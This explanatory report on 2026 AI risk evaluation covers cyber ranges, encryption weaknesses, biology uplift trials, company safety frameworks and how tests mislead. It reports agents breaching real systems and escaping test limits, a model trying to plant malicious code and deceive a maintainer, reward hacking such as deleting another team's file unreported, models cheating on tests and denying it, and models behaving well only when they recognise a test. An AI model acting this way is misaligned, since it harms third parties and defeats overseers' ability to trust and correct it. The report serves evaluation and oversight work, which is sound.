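METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't support the argument Toner reported, that AI research will remove AI's remaining weaknesses. Suppose models gain 10 points a year at tasks with checkable answers and 5 points a year at tasks that need judgment. If AI doubles the pace of progress on the checkable tasks alone, the gap will grow by 15 points a year instead of 5, so faster research would make AI more jagged.

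### Testing AI on an organisation's own work

A business outside the AI industry can learn little about its own work from the success rates of OpenAI's researchers, but it can run a similar study and avoid the selection problem. Morris and colleagues recommend publishing profiles of models' uneven abilities, partly to make the models more usable. Such a profile could help a business decide which models to try, though it would still have to test them on its own cases.

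In an invented example, an insurer wants AI to decide claims. It draws 200 claims at random from last year's files, so that nobody can pick ones that suit the AI. Its staff and the AI each decide all 200. Experienced assessors then grade the decisions without knowing who made them, because fluent writing or their opinions of AI might otherwise sway them.

A staff member takes half an hour per claim, which costs $20. Staff make a serious error in 3% of claims, and an error costs $300 on average, which adds $9 and brings the total to $29 per claim. The AI costs $1 per claim but makes serious errors in 12%, which adds $36 and brings its total to $37, or $8 more than staff.

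The insurer could have someone check the AI's decisions. Suppose checks take nine minutes each, or $6, and catch three quarters of the errors, and staff redo those claims for $20 each. Averaged over all claims, the missed errors cost $9 and the repeated work costs $1.80. Adding $6 for the check and $1 for the AI brings the total to $17.80 per claim, well below the cost of staff.

That average hides an important difference. Of the 200 claims, 160 were simple and 40 were complex. The AI got 5% of the simple ones wrong and 40% of the complex ones. If staff cost the same $29 on both, the costs per claim are:

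| Claims | Staff alone | AI alone | AI with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $29 | $16 | $11.50 |
| Complex | $29 | $121 | $43 |
| All | $29 | $37 | $17.80 |

The insurer does best by using AI with checking for simple claims and staff for complex ones, which lowers the average cost to $15. This only works if someone can tell the two kinds apart beforehand. The sample had 40 complex claims, so the AI's true error rate on them could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Staff are cheaper whenever that rate is above about 24%, so the insurer can be fairly confident in its choice, but a larger sample would be safer.

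The insurer also has to measure how long checking takes and how many errors its checkers catch, for example by slipping known errors into the decisions they review. The consultants in 2023 often accepted wrong answers from GPT-4. If the insurer's checkers caught only a third of the AI's errors, AI with checking would cost $31.80 per claim, more than staff alone. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which agents updated scientific programs, and much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

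The insurer should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model or the software around it. An upgrade can make a model worse at a particular job, as GPT-6.2 Sol's lower coding score showed. Rerunning the old claims shows what has changed, and adding recent ones keeps the sample close to the insurer's current work.

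## Evidence that AI can be dangerous without being general

In New Delhi, Bengio warned about AI abilities that could do far more damage than a wrongly decided insurance claim. He argued that AI may already be dangerous at some things while it is still weak at others. The weaknesses are still easy to show in late 2026, because even the best models struggle with routine office work. The evidence of danger needs more care, because it ranges from documented cases of people being harmed to simulations in which nobody could get hurt.

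### The evidence in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues could cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, in real software. Defenders look for the same flaws to fix them, so the result is evidence of skill rather than harm. AI companies had also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their products in cyber operations. Attackers evidently found AI useful, but a company can rarely tell from its records whether they could have carried out the operations without it.

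The best-documented harms were cruder ones, in which people used AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues did not doubt that these harms happen, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Harmful AI-generated images are the clearest support for Bengio's argument. An image generator can make them without being able to plan, write software or hold a conversation, because a person chooses the victim and spreads the picture. Fraud doesn't require AGI either, since a swindler may need AI only to write fluent messages and can handle the money personally.

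Harms such as fake images are a poor guide to larger dangers, because the victim has no defences for the AI to get past. Breaking through the defences of a bank or a power company takes a series of steps, any of which can fail. It is harder to tell whether a system with uneven abilities can manage every step, and most of the good evidence on this dates from after Bengio spoke.

### Attacks on simulated networks

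The AI Security Institute, whose director sat beside Bengio on the panel, tests hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a flaw to reach hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested a year later, succeeded at 73% of them. But each task covers only a few skills, and the institute points out that a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. It therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without help.

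| Range | What it simulates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April. A newer version: 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in May |
| Zero Energy | A well-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

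The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to The Decoder. Shah (2026) quotes the institute's May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The apparent doubling within weeks could be due to chance, because each model had only ten attempts and two equally good models would differ by that much fairly often. No earlier model had finished Cooling Tower.

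The Zero Energy results are more conclusive. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%.

Zero Energy was also a better test than the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges. The institute had deliberately left a weak route in those for models to find, but it put none in Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its ranges before. The newer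 model's median cost per success was $168, compared with $429 for the older one, and its median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had also mistakenly given the models extra access at the start, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore shows that the Astra models can take over a well-built network from that starting point with no security staff defending it. It doesn't show whether they could get in from outside or avoid detection. The institute nonetheless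 calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it believes the models can probably do more than it has measured.

OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model, rating GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, when it released the model in November. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating. OpenAI sells the model with added safeguards and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users.

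### What the general scores missed

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are a good test of Bengio's complaint about general measures. Astra scored only four points higher than Sol on Epoch AI's general index, but on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

The jump may exaggerate the difference in skill. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Small differences in skill also produce large differences in success rate over a long attack. In a hypothetical 30-step attack, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 4% of attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time would succeed in 74%. Sol may not have been far behind at any single skill, but the risk to the network's owner depends on how often the whole attack succeeds.

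Scores on individual skills can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra exploited only 39% of the recent flaws in one of OpenAI's tests, yet it took over Zero Energy every time it finished a run. An attacker doesn't need to exploit every flaw. If a model has an independent 39% chance of exploiting each of five flaws in a network, it has a 92% chance of exploiting at least one. So testing hacking separately from other abilities, as Bengio wanted, improves on a general score only if the test resembles a whole attack.

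In February, the institute's director said it was not yet seeing fully autonomous attacks. At that time, the realistic danger was a person using AI for some steps of an attack and doing the rest themselves. The Zero Energy results show that such a person is less necessary, at least in a network without active defenders.

### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also helped people attack the encryption that protects bank logins, messages and websites. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu of the company Cognition then used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

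According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. This was fast, skilled engineering on a known method, and people chose the project and supplied the computers. Most websites use 2048-bit keys, which are still far too large to factor this way. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of these chips can now break 1024-bit keys.

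A more serious discovery came to light on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries that weaken some of the encryption people now rely on. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. British and Australian agencies made similar appeals, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the American guidance the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

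Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

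Nobody has officially said which systems are affected, and outside experts disagree. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their views. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem covers both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, is "broken". But *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

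These statements conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers call a method "broken" if any attack on it is much faster than its designers intended. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. If an attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need 40,000 years. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps would take it two weeks. The public doesn't know where on this scale the new discoveries fall.

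Of the severe risks, this one comes closest to a danger posed by a single narrow ability. A model that can find a flaw in widely used encryption is dangerous even if it can't do everyday tasks such as keeping a calendar. No harm is known to have followed, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how the work was divided between the models and the researchers. The US government has treated the ability as dangerous in its own right. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work.

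### Biology

The evidence from biology is much weaker. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models would give such help.

An uplift study is the most direct way to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one group an AI system and the other only internet access, and compare how many people in each group complete the same harmless laboratory tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined. A biology quiz can't replace such a study because someone who knows what to do in a laboratory may still be unable to do it.

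The research organisation Active Site ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together represented a complex piece of virology work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6 (a large help).

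The trial and the companies' warnings don't contradict each other. The percentages for the full series correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling. The companies couldn't rule out a serious risk, and neither could this trial. It does suggest that models' high scores on written biology questions overstated how much they could help a beginner in the lab. Both the AI and the novices lacked practical skill. A trained biologist already has that skill, so might benefit more.

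The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Stronger ones may help beginners more, but perhaps not in proportion to their other gains. GPT-6 Astra barely beat its predecessor on a life-science test, although it was much better at hacking. This is one sign that progress in one dangerous field is a poor predictor of progress in another.

### When agents reached real systems

Controlled tests show what a system can do under conditions the testers choose, but not what it will do when those conditions fail. Several incidents in mid-2026 gave some evidence about that. An incident shows only that something happened at least once, and nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many similar runs passed without trouble.

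In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke free of their constraints during hacking tests. An intrusion harms a company even if the intruder damages nothing.

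The AI Security Institute had an incident of its own in July. It gave agents internet access during cybersecurity tests so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and some of them acted against people and systems outside the test. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

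The AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario to find out why (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

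This is the best evidence for the part of Bengio's answer that he called "intention". Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and did it anyway. An evaluator who measured only its hacking skill, or only its ability to answer questions about ethics, would not have predicted this. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had resumed most testing by the start of October.

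The models in these incidents don't look much like brilliant specialists. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the summer's test incidents, the models got in by basic means. They succeeded because they persisted over many steps and were free to act, and people had given them that freedom. In the institute's test, staff had given agents a hacking goal and internet access, with the usual safeguards off. Mythos 5 also needed some breadth, because it had to write code and try to manipulate a stranger in pursuit of one goal.

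### The attacks that haven't come

One objection is that if AI had been able to hack well since the spring, there would probably have been a wave of attacks by now. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* describes a version of this objection. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

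Statistics on attacks give the sceptics some support. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in early November, when Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Horne explained that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us" but can find old, neglected flaws on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

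The delay has several possible explanations. Developers restrict their most capable models and train the public versions to refuse. Defenders have used AI to find flaws first. Criminals who make good money from old methods have little reason to change, and victims may take months to notice an intrusion. The first two explanations would no longer apply if models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra became freely downloadable before organisations had fixed their systems. The lack of observed attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the capability is harmless, though it is good evidence that capability alone doesn't produce disaster.

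Comparatively simple uses of AI, such as fake images and scams, harm the most people, while the most capable systems have produced alarming test results but, so far, little known damage. One likely reason is that simple tools are widely available and their victims have few defences, whereas the best models are closely guarded and their targets are often well protected.

### How general the dangerous systems were

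Much of this evidence can also be read as counting against Bengio's argument. The systems that took over Zero Energy were not specialised hacking programs, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two strongest general models in the world. It investigated an unfamiliar network, tested ideas, wrote software and kept working for hours, as a good engineer or scientist would. On this reading, hacking is general ability applied to a network. The danger would then have grown because AI became more general, and people who watch for AGI would be watching roughly the right thing.

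Much of this is true. An image generator needed only one skill to do harm, but no narrow system has done anything like the Zero Energy attack. Bengio's phrase "dangerous capabilities" can make hacking sound like a single ability, but hacking at this level combines many. The assumption that a model weak at planning would stay weak at hacking was correct for several years.

But autonomous hacking turned out to require much less breadth than a person has. The two Astra models solved the range while still struggling in other tests with office processes, software engineering and admitting ignorance. Models with such gaps fall short of AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Bengio signed, so the dangerous ability came before AGI. Under the looser definition by Chen and colleagues, AGI came first, because it had already arrived when the institute ran its hardest tests. The network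 and the attack are the same under either definition, which rather supports Bengio's complaint about the word.

The institute could soon have better evidence for deciding between the two readings, because it expects to test other companies' models on the Zero Energy range. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. If models from every company solve the range in the order of their general scores, those scores predict danger better than Bengio allowed. If Fable 5.2 fails under the same conditions while models with lower general scores succeed, hacking depends heavily on something those scores don't measure.

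## Testing one ability at a time

Instead of waiting for AGI, Bengio proposed "very careful scientific evaluation" of each ability, but he didn't describe how to carry it out. Later in the session, according to the Digital Watch transcript, Adam Beaumont of the AI Security Institute advised evaluators to be clear about what they are trying to measure and to make sure their test measures it, since some evaluations "can be quite misleading".

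### From a feared harm to a decision

An evaluator starts with a harm and works back to the ability needed to cause it. Suppose a criminal gang wants to take over a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Plenty of gangs can already write a convincing email, so a model that writes one adds little. Far fewer can get from one infected computer to control of a well-defended network. The evaluator would measure whether AI can do this, because if it could, many more gangs could attack hospitals.

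The tasks should resemble the actions that would cause the harm. A simulated network is a better test than a written quiz, and better still if it has the defences a real hospital network would have.

Evaluators also need to give the model a fair chance to show what it can do, which they call elicitation. They provide suitable tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing time, and they switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. Beaumont said results change when a model can use more tokens, and that his institute was adjusting its evaluations to allow for this.

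The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit is about 3%. Even a 3% success rate may be too high if an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

A success rate means little without a comparison. If the model would act alone, the natural comparison is with skilled people doing the same tasks. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of their time. The evaluator also faces awkward choices, such as how to treat people who fail. ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons rise by 28–47% if the calculation accounts for failed human attempts. If the danger is a person using the model, the right comparison is between people who have the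 model and similar people who don't, which requires an uplift trial.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. A developer who sets the threshold afterwards, with a nearly finished product to sell, will be tempted to put it just above the product's score.

The safeguards then need their own tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It lists the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who made 50 independent attempts would therefore have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a 95% chance with Neon. A developer can reduce the risk by improving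 the model's refusals and by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests.

Finally, the evaluator tests again whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change. Models still in training must be retested too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

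### An uplift trial in numbers

In a hypothetical uplift trial, 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them, chosen at random, with an AI system. Of the 100 with AI, 18 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it, so the measured uplift is 8 percentage points.

Chance alone could produce a difference of this size, because another 200 novices would have given slightly different results. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from trial to trial:

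√(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, runs from −1.6 to 17.6 points. The AI might slightly lower the success rate or nearly triple it.

The table shows the same success rates in trials of three sizes. The last column gives each trial's chance of detecting a real increase in the success rate from 10% to 20%.

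| People in each group | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | 95% interval for the uplift | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 9 | −5.5 to 21.5 points | 29% |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | −1.6 to 17.6 points | 51% |
| 400 | 40 | 72 | 3.2 to 12.8 points | 98% |

With 100 people in each group, researchers would miss a true doubling about half the time. They would need about 200 in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. If success were rarer, and the AI raised the rate from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 in each group.

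Suppose the developer had set its threshold at an uplift of 10 points. All three intervals include 10, so none of these trials can show whether the model is above or below the threshold, although the largest one shows that the AI helps. The decision then depends on the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the uplift is below 10 points, it has to add safeguards in all three cases. If it needs safeguards only once a trial has shown an uplift above 10 points, it can release the model without them, and it has a reason to keep its trials small.

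Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by scoring each stage of the task, since many more novices will finish a stage than the whole task. But they can't do much about the delay. By the time Active Site published its virology trial, developers had released newer models than the ones it tested.

### Separate thresholds in company frameworks

Several AI companies already organise their safety rules by ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version, tracks three kinds of capability:

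- biological and chemical capabilities, which could make it easier to create and use weapons
- cybersecurity capabilities, which could allow attacks on a large scale
- AI self-improvement, which could make AI harder for people to control

OpenAI rates models separately in each category, so a model can reach the top level, "Critical", in one and not in the others. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach that level in any category. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

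OpenAI acted before it was certain. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes tighter security for the company's research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Constantin reports that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. The company's new monitoring system checks every token a model produces and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It uses about 20% more computing power.

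OpenAI ran further tests and confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. The company released Astra later that month with stronger safeguards.

The weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also change the rules. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but OpenAI announced the rewrite just as a model was reaching the highest level.

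Anthropic has already changed its approach. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, with capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry and rules for publishing "Risk Reports". GovAI considered the new approach more honest on balance than keeping commitments that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. A report can discuss how several abilities combine, which is hard to do with a list of thresholds, but outsiders can more easily hold a company to a fixed threshold.

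### Outside evaluators

The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Beaumont told the New Delhi panel that he was especially proud of Inspect, software the institute built to run AI evaluations. It is open source, so anyone can check how it works, and many companies and governments use it. He hoped that in 2026 there would be a wide range of independent evaluators who could bring scientific rigour to this work.

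Other panellists saw practical problems. Alondra Nelson worried that every group would devise its own kind of evaluation, and wanted researchers to agree on a few standard ones. Josephine Teo thought it unreasonable to expect users to check AI for themselves. She compared AI with an IKEA couch, which the company might have jumped on 25,000 times before selling it. Users want similar assurance about AI, but it is harder to test because, unlike a couch, it has many unpredictable uses and can behave differently in a laboratory.

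Outside evaluators have gained more access since then, though usually on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not much of the evidence for them.

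Both companies have also made more formal arrangements. Anthropic changed its policy in April so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors will see much more than someone testing a public product can, but they depend on OpenAI for access and could lose it by being too critical.

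### Testing what a system tends to do

Bengio wanted evaluators to examine "intention" as well as capability, which requires a different kind of test. Evaluators testing whether a model can break into a network help it as much as they can, and one clear success is enough. When they test whether it tends to cheat, they give it an ordinary job with an opportunity to cheat and leave it alone. They need many runs in many situations, because one honest run is weak evidence that the model doesn't tend to cheat.

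Gray Swan tests for one behavior, reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

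| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures come from Gray Swan and cover six of the 20 models it tested. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its cheating rate. Even Astra's rate could matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If Astra cheated on 0.8% of real tasks, a batch of 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating. The real rate is probably lower, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat.

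Good behaviour in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least in these tests, yet in Artificial Analysis's tests it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know an answer. Few people who are careful not to cheat would bluff that often. But some tendencies go together. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on Gray Swan's test of cheating and on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

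An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

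The habit also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, versus 2% of the others. Gray Swan's figures may therefore be a poor guide for a business that plans to run agents in teams, and the business would have to test them in teams.

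### How tests mislead

Cheating is one cause of the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues described, because it can make a model look more capable in tests than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average under normal instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system.

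Telling models not to cheat helped, but not consistently. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. Evaluators have to read the records of what the models did, because asking the models afterwards doesn't work either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute study cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it.

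Evaluators then have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Some of Sol's submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. Sol's estimated time horizon was much longer if METR counted such runs as successes rather than failures. Neither choice is clearly right, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

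Older tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly full marks and evaluators can no longer use the test to tell a strong model from a much stronger one. Developers may also have trained on the answers. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this, although that makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality. Cheating can make a test look saturated before it is, and Anthropic had reported near-perfect scores on Cybench, the benchmark in Kouremetis's study, without checking for it.

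Models that recognise tests may be the hardest problem. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other runs. Evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while users will experience 5%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%. The developer will think the model has improved, although the rate for users will still be 5%.

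Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, and can keep monitoring the model after release. Neither fully solves the problem, because models can sometimes evade monitoring too.

Testing abilities separately can also miss dangerous combinations. In the institute's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 combined coding with deception. A coding test and a persuasion test might each have measured one skill accurately without showing that the model would use them together. Evaluators can't test every combination, because even ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. They have to work out which combinations could lead to serious harm.

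Cheating and leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation makes it look less capable. A business choosing a model should worry more about overestimates, because it might pay for a model that can't do the job, but a security agency should worry more about underestimates, which might lead it to allow the release of a model that can do serious damage.

### Abilities missing from the list

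The main objection to Bengio's approach is that nobody can list every ability that might become dangerous. An evaluator who tests ten abilities carefully may learn nothing about an eleventh. Bengio made this point himself at the start of the session, when he spoke of "many unknown unknowns". His example was the psychological effects of AI on its users, which he said nobody could have imagined a year earlier.

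OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track show how such gaps arise. In its update to the framework, OpenAI says a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria are a sensible way to keep the list short, but they exclude any danger that nobody knows how to measure, however serious, and may exclude slow ones too. Bengio told the panel that AI's effects on society could become catastrophic at a slower pace because so many people will be using it. A company that tracked only OpenAI's three categories could overlook these effects.

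General measures can help here. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a rise in a model's overall score is a reason to suspect that it has also improved at things nobody has tested. Evaluators could respond to such a rise by repeating their tests and looking for abilities that aren't on the list. Time horizons would suit this purpose quite well, because evaluators would be looking for change, and ErnestScribbler found the growth rate of time horizons to be much more certain than their level. OpenAI already does something similar by requiring its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, whatever that model's particular strengths.

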